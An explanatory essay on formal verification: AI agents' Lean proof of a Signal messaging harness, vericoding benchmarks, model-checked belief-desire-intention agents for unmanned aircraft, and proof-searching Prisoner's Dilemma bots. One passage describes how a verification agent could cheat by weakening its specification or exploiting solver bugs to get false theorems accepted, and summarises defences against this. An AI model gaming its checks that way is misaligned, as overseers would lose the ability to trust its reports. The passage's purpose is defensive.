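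EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers wrote a small command-line program that uses libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They compiled it for AArch64, the instruction set of the ARM processors in most phones, and proved their theorems about the resulting machine code, so the proof does not rely on the compiler being correct. They did not verify the whole app or all of libsignal, and they left out key generation, the step that creates a user's secret keys.

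The properties concern what an attacker can learn or forge. They include the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, as well as forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Signal achieves this by deriving each new key from the previous one with a function that is impractical to reverse, then deleting the old key. Post-compromise security means that an attacker who copied the keys once and then lost access will eventually be unable to read new messages, because the two phones keep mixing fresh secrets into their keys. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that this recovery fails if the attacker still has access to the phone's secrets.

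DeepMind used two kinds of proof for these properties. A computational proof shows that any efficient attacking program has almost no chance of success unless it can break one of the underlying cryptographic components. The researchers proved the four properties this way for attackers with ordinary computers. For an attacker who records messages now and tries to decrypt them with a future quantum computer, they gave a symbolic proof that the initial handshake stays secret. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect and only the right key can undo it, so they can miss an attack that exploits the mathematics of the encryption itself. The result about quantum attackers therefore rests on more idealised assumptions than the other results, and it covers only secrecy. In the published design of the handshake, the assurance that you are talking to the right person still depends on a problem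 that is hard for ordinary computers but that a quantum computer might solve.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware, around 1.2 million of them concern the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the machine instructions carry it out. Lean's kernel checked all of these lines. The theorems mean what they should only if about 26,000 further lines are also right. Those lines contain the security specifications and describe how an AArch64 processor executes each instruction. They amount to one line to trust for every 250 that a machine can check, but they are still three times the length of the seL4 code.

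The proof also does not cover the low-level cryptographic components. The researchers instead used contracts, which state what each component does when it receives suitable inputs. The proof shows that Signal's protocol is secure if the components meet their contracts and if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Other teams have verified such components. Apple, for example, has published proofs that its code for two new encryption and signature algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers, matches the official American standards.

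ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri as calling this the first formal verification, with or without AI, of the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol. Most earlier work on protocols verified only the design, but programmers can introduce errors when they turn a sound design into code. Even a perfect theorem about libsignal would not protect someone whose phone runs a tampered version of the app that copies each message before encrypting it.

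### Sound proofs with wrong descriptions

Libcrux, a cryptographic library whose developers had verified much of its code, shows what can go wrong below a contract. In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi published a collection of errors in it. One, which had become known the previous November, affected ARM processors that lack a special instruction for computing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. On those processors the library used a substitute function that computed wrong hashes. The proofs relied on a written description of what the function computes, but nobody had proved that the function matched the description, so the proofs remained valid despite the error. DeepMind's theorem would not rule out an error of this kind, because it assumes that the hash function works.

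A design can also contain an error before anyone writes code. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) analysed the Double Ratchet, the part of Signal's protocol that renews the keys, and found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy. They confirmed two of the attacks in the main implementation. The third was in the specification, so a program proven to follow the specification would still have had the flaw. Signal's developers have since fixed all three problems.

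The remedy for a flaw like the third is to prove that the program keeps messages secret, not only that it follows the published design. DeepMind did this, but somebody still has to define secrecy correctly. The definition has to state which keys an attacker may steal, when, and which messages should remain safe afterwards. If it assumes attackers can't do something that real attackers do, the theorem will be true but falsely reassuring.

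DeepMind tested its definitions by putting two bugs that Signal had fixed long before back into isolated copies of the code. For each copy, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violated a security theorem. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove the copies secure, which could simply mean that the prover was not good enough. The test shows that the specifications are strict enough to exclude two mistakes that real programmers made, but two is a small sample, and the specifications may not exclude mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

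### Cheap proofs and costly specifications

A year earlier, AI could not have done this reliably. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested AI models on vericoding, which means writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers do much of the proving.

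By October 2026 agents had proved every theorem in VeriContest, another benchmark of Rust programs. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 proved the fifty hardest theorems at a low-effort setting, so the strongest models weren't necessary. Verus proofs of the same programs were already public and might have been in the models' training data, but there were no Lean versions to memorize.

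Working software is harder to verify than benchmark problems, which are small. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) accompanies a public release of verified code from SymCrypt, a cryptographic library maintained by Microsoft. The release covers ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys, and SHA-3, a hash function, and includes the specifications and proofs. Such code is hard to verify because programmers have rearranged it for speed, so it looks little like the published algorithm. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* lists bit manipulations and special processor instructions among the differences. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, into Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original proof to work from, so the result is better evidence of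 the effort needed to translate a large proof than of the effort needed to find one.

In June, Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, presented a comparison that gives some idea of how much time AI can save. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital money. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. With help from Claude, Sergey needed 27 working days for 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. The AI repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were several versions behind the models of late 2026, so he might have less to do today.

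Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that DeepMind produced the Signal proof as a research project and that Google would not disclose its cost. The four weeks it took are not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code and because calendar time is a poor measure of effort when many agents are working. The fall in human effort is still enormous. The Signal proof's 6.5 million lines make it more than thirty times as long as the 2009 seL4 proof, and no team of people could have written that much in a month.

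Most of DeepMind's effort went into the specification, and its paper concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers also found that writing specifications against real code stress-tested the published research on the protocol, because ambiguities that a human reader passes over have to be settled before Lean will accept a definition. VeriContest comes with its specifications already written, so *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open whether the same success carries over to software whose specifications someone has to write from scratch.

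DeepMind's agents helped draft the specifications, but human experts reviewed every one. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that letting AI write the specifications without this review would be like letting it set its own exams. An agent rewarded for verified programs could easily cheat by changing the specification. For example, if it had to prove that a program sorts any list correctly, it could add the condition that the list has fewer than two entries. A program that does nothing would then pass, because such a list is already sorted.

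*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) assumes from the start that agents may cheat. Many verification tools, including Verus, rely on automatic solvers, large programs that search for a counterexample and report that none exists. An agent could exploit a bug in the solver to get a false theorem accepted. To prevent this, the solver must supply a certificate, a list of small logical steps, which a simple checker then verifies. Agents built such checkers and proved them correct, and one was as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. For the software packages in the study, this removed the need to trust Verus's solver, z3. The specifications, and the tools that stop agents from changing them, are still ordinary code, which *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* calls "the weaker link".

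### The software around a neural network

These methods apply to AI systems too, because a neural network runs on ordinary software. Much of that software multiplies matrices. A layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W. Each number in the result, Wx, is found by multiplying the entries of x by the corresponding weights in one row of W and adding the products. Fast programs for this are complicated because they split the work among thousands of small processors and change the order of the additions. It would be useful to prove that, for every W and x, such a program returns Wx to within a stated rounding error.

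Such a theorem would rule out bugs in the multiplication that make a network behave differently on the machines that serve customers than it did in the laboratory. With such a bug, the safety tests are in effect tests of a different network. Work on these proofs has begun. *AutoAssumption* (2026) uses AI to search for new algorithms for machine-learning systems and to write Lean proofs about them. Its instructions require every definition in the Lean file to correspond to a named part of the code, because otherwise the proof does not apply to the program that actually runs.

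But the theorem holds for all weights W, and the weights determine what the network chooses. The theorem is equally true of a network trained to answer honestly and one trained to deceive, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Extending the proof to the compiler, the chip and the operating system would guarantee only that the machine computes what the weights specify, even if that causes harm.

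The words "for every" are more helpful when the theorem is about a kernel. The seL4 proof covers every program that might run on the kernel, so it would cover a neural network even if no one understood the network. If the kernel has not given the network's program access to a region of memory, no sequence of requests will let the program reach it, as long as the proof's assumptions about hardware and timing hold. Verified encryption could similarly keep a network, or someone trying to steal its weights, from reading messages without the key. These protections don't stop a network from misusing access it has been given. For example, a network with permission to send email can send a harmful one even when the kernel works correctly.

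How much of this protection is practical for a developer depends on how much work the proofs take, which few people have measured. The post *please measure verification burden* argues that without such measurements, designers of AI security schemes will either rely on proofs that take too much work to produce or leave out proofs that would have been well worth the effort. It also distinguishes one-time work from recurring work. An operating-system module needs a proof once, and again when someone changes it. If an AI writes new programs all day and each must come with a proof, the proof work continues for as long as the AI keeps writing.

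A theorem about what a network chooses would have to concern one particular set of weights, and it would need a description of acceptable choices to compare them with. The seL4 team could prove refinement because people had written the C code to carry out a design, and each function had a purpose that its programmer could state. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, and nobody writes down an abstract description that the weights are supposed to refine.

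## An aircraft agent whose beliefs and goals are written out

Programmers write out what some agents should choose and why, and the agents run on that written account. The usual design is the BDI architecture, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's beliefs are the stored, possibly incomplete or wrong, information it has about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These names are metaphors. A belief, for example, is a database entry such as "altitude(1000)".

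The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster give the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If it believes it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of getting to the shop, buys food there, adopts the goal of getting home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. They call such a program a rational agent because it has explicit reasons for its choices. Anyone can look up which plan it was following and which beliefs and goals led it to choose that plan.

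Rules like these are a poor way to keep an aircraft level, so engineers build the system in layers. The rational agent at the top might choose a destination, and an autopilot works out the continuous adjustments needed to fly there. The agent acts again only if something changes, such as a fault developing or another aircraft coming too close. Software between the layers turns measurements into beliefs. If a sensor reports an aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8 degrees, the agent receives only the belief that the separation is safe or unsafe.

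This division makes proof practical because the agent's choices depend on a limited number of true-or-false facts, even though the aircraft can be in infinitely many positions. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that proofs might cover only the top layer of an agent. Here that layer is a separate program that engineers can verify by itself.

### Trying every input

The method of Fisher, Dennis and Webster starts with a list of everything the agent can receive from the rest of the system and every command it can send. The engineers then place the agent in an artificial environment that may send any combination of those inputs at any time. They assume nothing about how the world behaves, not even that the agent's actions have any effect. A model checker, a program that explores every state another program can reach, then searches for a run that breaks the specification.

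In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later overview, Dennis describes a toy robot with two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is a path. The specification is that it must try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The two yes/no inputs give four cases. With neither an obstacle nor a path, no plan applies. With only a path the robot follows it, and with only an obstacle it stops. With both, it follows whichever plan has priority. If the programmer gave priority to following the path, the robot drives at the obstacle, and the checker reports this case. Dennis finds that the errors the method reveals are typically of this kind, in which a program mishandles several events at once.

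A third input, such as a low-battery alert, would make eight cases, and n inputs make 2ⁿ. An agent with a memory needs a longer search, because its inputs can change at every step. Three inputs over five steps can arrive in 8⁵, or 32,768, different sequences. The checker backs up and tries another path whenever it reaches a state it has already explored, so it does not have to follow each sequence to the end. If the number of states is finite, the search finishes and covers runs of any length.

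The checker in this work, Agent Java PathFinder, extends a tool developed at NASA. It runs the agent's actual program on a modified virtual machine that can save a state, try one input, then return and try another. Many model checkers instead examine a simplified model of a program, so someone has to check that the model matches the program. If Agent Java PathFinder finds a violation, it prints the run that led to it. If it finds none, the result is as general as a proof. But that result depends on the checker's own code being correct, because the search doesn't produce a proof that a small independent program could check.

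### Never knowingly unsafe

A traditional safety specification has the form □¬bad. The sign □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that nothing bad ever happens. The heater's specification had this form, and proving it required a model of the room. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues replace this form with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". The agent must believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening.

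They also want the agent never to choose deliberately what it believes to be unsafe. With I for "the agent intends" and ◇ for "at some moment in the future", one way to write this is:

□(B(g ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I g)

The agent never intends a goal g when it believes that achieving g will eventually lead to something bad. Engineers can check formulas about beliefs and intentions without a model of the world, because beliefs and intentions are entries in the program's memory.

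Fisher, Dennis and Webster compare this to judging people by whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had. Regulators who certify an ordinary aircraft assume that its pilot will try to fly safely, since nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions. Engineers can inspect an agent's intentions, so they can prove that it will try to fly safely instead of assuming it. They can also distinguish an agent that did not know about a danger from one that knew and went ahead. Yudkowsky wanted a theorem about what an AI tries to do, and it is achievable here because "believes" and "intends" have exact definitions.

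The order of ¬ and B matters. The formula □¬B bad requires that the agent never believe something bad is happening, and an agent whose sensors are disconnected would satisfy it. The formula □B¬bad requires that the agent always believe nothing bad is happening, but an agent that assumes this by default would satisfy it too. To conclude anything about the world from either formula, we need further assumptions that connect the agent's beliefs to the facts.

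Dennis and colleagues show how to add assumptions about the world to a proof about an agent's beliefs, using a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person trapped after an earthquake. The checker established that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assume that the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, that the robot is always in the square it believes it is in, and that the person stays still. Under these assumptions the robot will find the person, because otherwise it would eventually visit the person's square without seeing anyone, which contradicts the assumption about its sensors. If the person could crawl from square to square, the argument would fail, because the two might keep missing each other. Checking the beliefs first and adding the assumptions afterwards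 makes the assumptions about sensors, motors and survivors explicit, whereas a simulation might hide them in its code.

### Twenty-three requirements for an unmanned aircraft

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied the method to an agent that flies a virtual aircraft through simulated British airspace. The agent repeatedly checks seven subsystems for new information, including air traffic control, the fuel system and a sensor that detects nearby aircraft. The study lists 23 requirements, eight of which come from the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow by law. The other 15 come from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does even when no rule requires it, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

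Some rules keep their meaning when translated into logic. The rule that an aircraft must not taxi without permission becomes □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven), which means that the agent never believes it is taxiing unless it also believes it has clearance. Other rules lose most of their content. One requires aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. All three became the same formula, which states that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula does not mention turning right, which the route planner handles, and Webster and colleagues assume that the planner, autopilot and sensors all work correctly. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, an agent that reacted an hour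 later would still satisfy the formula.

To check the rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, the team needed a world model that included distances. They modelled a single head-on encounter and had the checker vary the range at which the sensor notices the intruder, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart every time. With the longest range, the model put their closest approach at 1,129 feet, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly, and when the team added a realistic turning rate, the figure fell to 929 feet, which still satisfied the rule. The original error of 309 feet was harmless only because the margin above the 500-foot limit happened to be larger. A detailed model can also make the search less general, because it covers only the encounters someone thought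 to describe, while the cruder environment sends every possible alert.

The checker also found a bug that simulated flights had missed. The agent was required to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that an old reading could not remain beside a new one. It received readings at three points in its mission but deleted them at only two. It could therefore believe in two different fuel levels and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. The simulated flights never revealed this because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the team corrected the program, the checker took almost two hours to confirm that it met the requirement.

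### The least bad plan

An agent that follows the Rules of the Air may find that none of its plans works. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that asks a separate planner for more options when this happens. The planner labels each option with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the designers rank those concerns by seriousness. The agent chooses the option whose worst violation is least serious, and breaks ties by comparing the lesser violations.

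In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on a runway that a piloted aircraft is crossing. Damage to itself has rank 1, damage to airport equipment rank 2, hitting people rank 3, and hitting a piloted aircraft rank 4, the most serious. Turning left endangers the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right endangers the aircraft and a member of staff, and continuing straight ahead endangers the other aircraft. The agent turns left because the worst violation there has only rank 2. In another scenario, it is short of fuel and must choose between a field with power lines, a field with people in it and an empty road. Landing in the field with power lines and landing on the road have the same worst violation, damage to critical infrastructure, but the field also carries a risk of hitting objects on the ground, so the agent lands on the road.

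The team verified the agent in a scenario where an intruder might keep blocking its escape. The checker went through every order in which the agent's plans could fail and confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. The team checked four formulas, one for each concern, and each check required 54 states and took less than half a minute.

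The theorem shows that the agent obeys the ranking, but the ranking may be a poor one. The agent considers whether a plan risks violating a concern but ignores how likely that is. Suppose the left turn were blocked, turning right would almost certainly kill the staff member, and going straight ahead carried a one-in-a-million risk of hitting the other aircraft. The agent would turn right, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also relies on the planner's labels, which the team wrote by hand for each scenario in the prototype. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the agent chooses its actions but not its ethical policy.

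According to Webster and colleagues, the Rules of the Air may be incomplete or even inconsistent, and the safest course is sometimes to break a rule.

### When the assumptions fail

Dennis's figures for a cruise control agent show how quickly the number of states grows. The agent has four yes/no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations at each step. The full search covered 4,906 states in 32 minutes. When the engineers assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the search covered 1,677 states in eight minutes.

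Real drivers may break both assumptions, so the engineers used the written assumptions to produce a monitor that checks them while the agent runs. To test it, they removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated dangerously. The altered program was still correct, but only under the assumptions. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the violation and issued a warning. The system could then hand control to a human or enter a fail-safe mode, but Dennis does not discuss which it should do.

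A monitor like this one detects events that the verification ruled out. It would not detect a camera's failure to register a pedestrian, because the agent would receive no alert, and the verification allows for that. Engineers have to check separately whether the agent's beliefs are true, by analysing and testing the sensors.

The search is also slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which concerns a rival agent language, criticises Agent Java PathFinder for exploring the whole state space again for every property. One remedy is to verify the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Dennis describes a rescue rover with one agent that sets targets, another that carries out plans, and a route planner. Engineers proved a statement about each part with a tool suited to it. The plan agent requests a recharge if the battery is low, the target agent then makes the charger the target,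 and every route from the planner includes the target. Together, these statements imply that a rover that needs to recharge will head for the charger if a route exists. However, this conclusion holds only for particular positions on the map, because the engineers verified the target agent only for those positions.

### Neural networks and language models in the same design

People cannot write rules for everything. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends using explicit logic for high-level decisions and confining neural networks to tasks such as recognising objects. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) follows this advice in a design that had not yet been built. Its example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. All information in the system passes through a central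 part that contains a BDI agent and an "explainer". If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point, the explainer has the agent try out the instruction without moving the rover, then reports what prevented it. But if an image classifier mistakes a drum for a shadow, the agent will acquire a false belief, act correctly on it and give an accurate explanation of its reasons.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) would let language models propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine which proposals the agent adopts and when it drops them. Engineers could verify such an agent by treating the language model as another source of arbitrary inputs, so that the theorem would hold whatever the model proposed. The proposals would have to come in a limited number of forms that the rules can examine, so the model could not submit them as paragraphs of ordinary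 English.

Other designs give the language model a larger role. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one in which developers write plans in restricted English and a neural network judges whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's condition. In another, a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions within a BDI structure. People can still read the agent's beliefs and intentions, but the reasons for changing them lie in the network's weights. A model checker that allowed for every possible output would soon find a case in which the agent intends something it believes to be dangerous, unless a separate rule rejected such intentions. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language-model calls to the existing agent toolkit ASTRA, reports little earlier work on such combinations in established software.

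Another approach is to leave the language model in charge and check the plans it writes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work that translates such plans into formal models and applies a model checker. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified whether plans met their specifications with an F1 score of 96.3% (F1 penalises both false alarms and misses). But nobody had verified that the formal models meant the same as the plans, and the model checker's search becomes impractically long as plans grow. Methods that analyse a fixed workflow in advance are also limited because most realistic agents make up their plans as they go.

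Verifying only the top layer is most useful when that layer makes the important choices. If a language model writes the plans, verified rules above it can reject any plan they classify as dangerous, but the model still determines which plans are available.

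## Programs that read each other's source code

The checker that verified the aircraft agent treated other aircraft as a source of arbitrary alerts. That is enough to avoid a collision, but an agent that must decide whether to trust another agent has to reason about how the other one decides. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of this problem. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets none. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

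Programs can do better if each reads the other's source code before choosing. For example, a program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a player who swapped one for a program that defects would get 1 point instead of 2. But an extra comment in one copy is enough to make both defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails, because if the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes.

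In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues instead designed programs that search for proofs about each other. The six researchers, including Yudkowsky, did the work at a MIRI workshop. They restricted the programs enough that anyone can calculate the result of every match between them.

### "It is provable that"

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because both are texts, and a number can encode any text. For a sentence φ of arithmetic, □φ is the sentence "φ has a proof in PA". (In the aircraft agent's specifications the same sign meant "at every moment from now on". Logicians use it for both.)

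One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only means that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves it only for sentences that PA can prove anyway:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that PA proves ψ. Then PA also proves □ψ, the statement that ψ is provable, and φ follows from ψ and □ψ. This reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. We assumed that PA proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ. That is what ψ means, so PA proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and φ follows.

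Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*. Let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof in PA, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. We can add the consistency of PA as a new axiom to get a system called PA+1.

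### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when the proof search has a very high limit. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

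The FairBots cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The sign ∧ means "and". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A. This is the definition of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each.
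4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This joins lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot searches through all proofs, so it eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. The argument doesn't rely on comparing the two programs' source code, so it also works if one FairBot is written in Python and the other in C++.

Suppose FairBot meets DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. But PA proves that DefectBot defects, because its code contains no other instruction. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, FairBot finds no proof and defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because this would require proving that a false sentence has no proof in PA, which amounts to PA proving its own consistency. PA+1 can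 prove it. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot never cooperates with any program that defects against it, assuming that PA proves only true sentences.

Small changes to a design can reverse the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the five lines above with "cooperates" and "defects" exchanged. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this match and many others in Lean, for versions of the bots with limited proof search.

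They also found an error in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Once its search limit is high enough, DIMCID defects against everyone, but the 2022 paper said it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, which makes the sentence true whatever the opponent does, because its "if" part is false. So the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

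### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 2 points when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things in the world "cooperate" without predicting anyone's behaviour. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but does not. This gives the host no reason to cooperate in return by infecting friends.

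PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot does not defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can prove this, so PrudentBot and FairBot each need only a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem shows that these proofs exist, as it does for two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, but they would not if both tests used PA, because PA cannot prove that a search for proofs will fail.

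PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if an agent of this kind checks only how the opponent acts toward the agent itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. When the agent's cooperation with FairBot is provable, so is FairBot's cooperation with the agent, and the agent's tests then give the same results for FairBot as for CooperateBot.

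### Why every match has a computable result

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A formula determines whether a modal agent cooperates. The formula can mention how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards a fixed list of simpler agents, and it can use "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, but every mention of an action must be inside a □. A modal agent can therefore respond only to what is provable about its opponent's behaviour, not to the wording of the opponent's code, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent.

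The post *modal combat* works out a match by substituting the opponent's formula into the agent's own and evaluating the result. This is a formula of provability logic, which describes what PA can prove about provability. Unlike arithmetic as a whole, provability logic has a procedure that settles every formula. For a match, the procedure can work in levels. At level 0, every sentence of the form □φ counts as true. At each higher level, □φ is true if φ is true at all the levels below. Because every mention of an action is inside a □, the agents' actions at one level depend only on lower levels.

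| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The table gives the action of the agent named first. Its real action is the one it settles on at high levels. Level 0 corresponds to an inconsistent PA, which would prove everything, so FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot. PA proves an outcome if it holds at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it holds from level 1 upwards. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not.

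The calculation always ends. A □ sentence that is false at one level stays false at every higher level, so if a match involves ten such sentences, their values can change at most ten times. Once all of them have the same values at two successive levels, they keep those values at every higher level. Two of the researchers wrote a program that does these calculations and used it to check the paper's results.

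Rice's theorem does not prevent this calculation, because modal agents are not arbitrary programs. But the calculation requires both players to be modal agents. If FairBot's opponent simulates some program M and cooperates once M stops, predicting the result for every M would mean solving the halting problem. FairBot's protection against exploitation, however, holds against every opponent, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

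### Proof search with a limit

The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so it never reaches a decision if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch studied a version that checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if it doesn't find one. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to this version, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k characters, so Critch proved a replacement theorem. Let φ(k) be a sentence about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Roughly, if PA proves for every k that φ(k) is true whenever it has a proof of up to k characters, then φ(k) does have such a proof for all sufficiently large k. Two limited FairBots therefore cooperate when k is large enough, and so do differently written programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that their opponent cooperates.

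How large k has to be is an open problem, according to Levine. The search is also too slow to run in practice, because even an alphabet of ten characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of a hundred characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do without running them.

Critch assumed that when PA, or a similar system, verifies one of its own proofs, the verification is at most a fixed number of times longer than the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for one particular system and showed that this bound is enough. AI agents wrote most of their 159,000 lines of Lean, and the bound alone took 96,000 of those lines. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions. In a related project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, people proved the outcomes of all 45 pairings of nine programs, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of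 them again by itself.

PrudentBot also has a limited version, but nobody knows whether two limited PrudentBots cooperate. Each would have to prove that the other defects against DefectBot, which means proving that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing. That proof may itself need more than k characters. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1, but a stronger proof system does not help when the limit is on proof length. If the proof is too long, limited PrudentBots defect against each other and against limited FairBots.

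### Agents that do not search for proofs

Barasz and colleagues showed that such cooperation was possible, but did not show that it was practical. They acknowledged that their setting was artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations.

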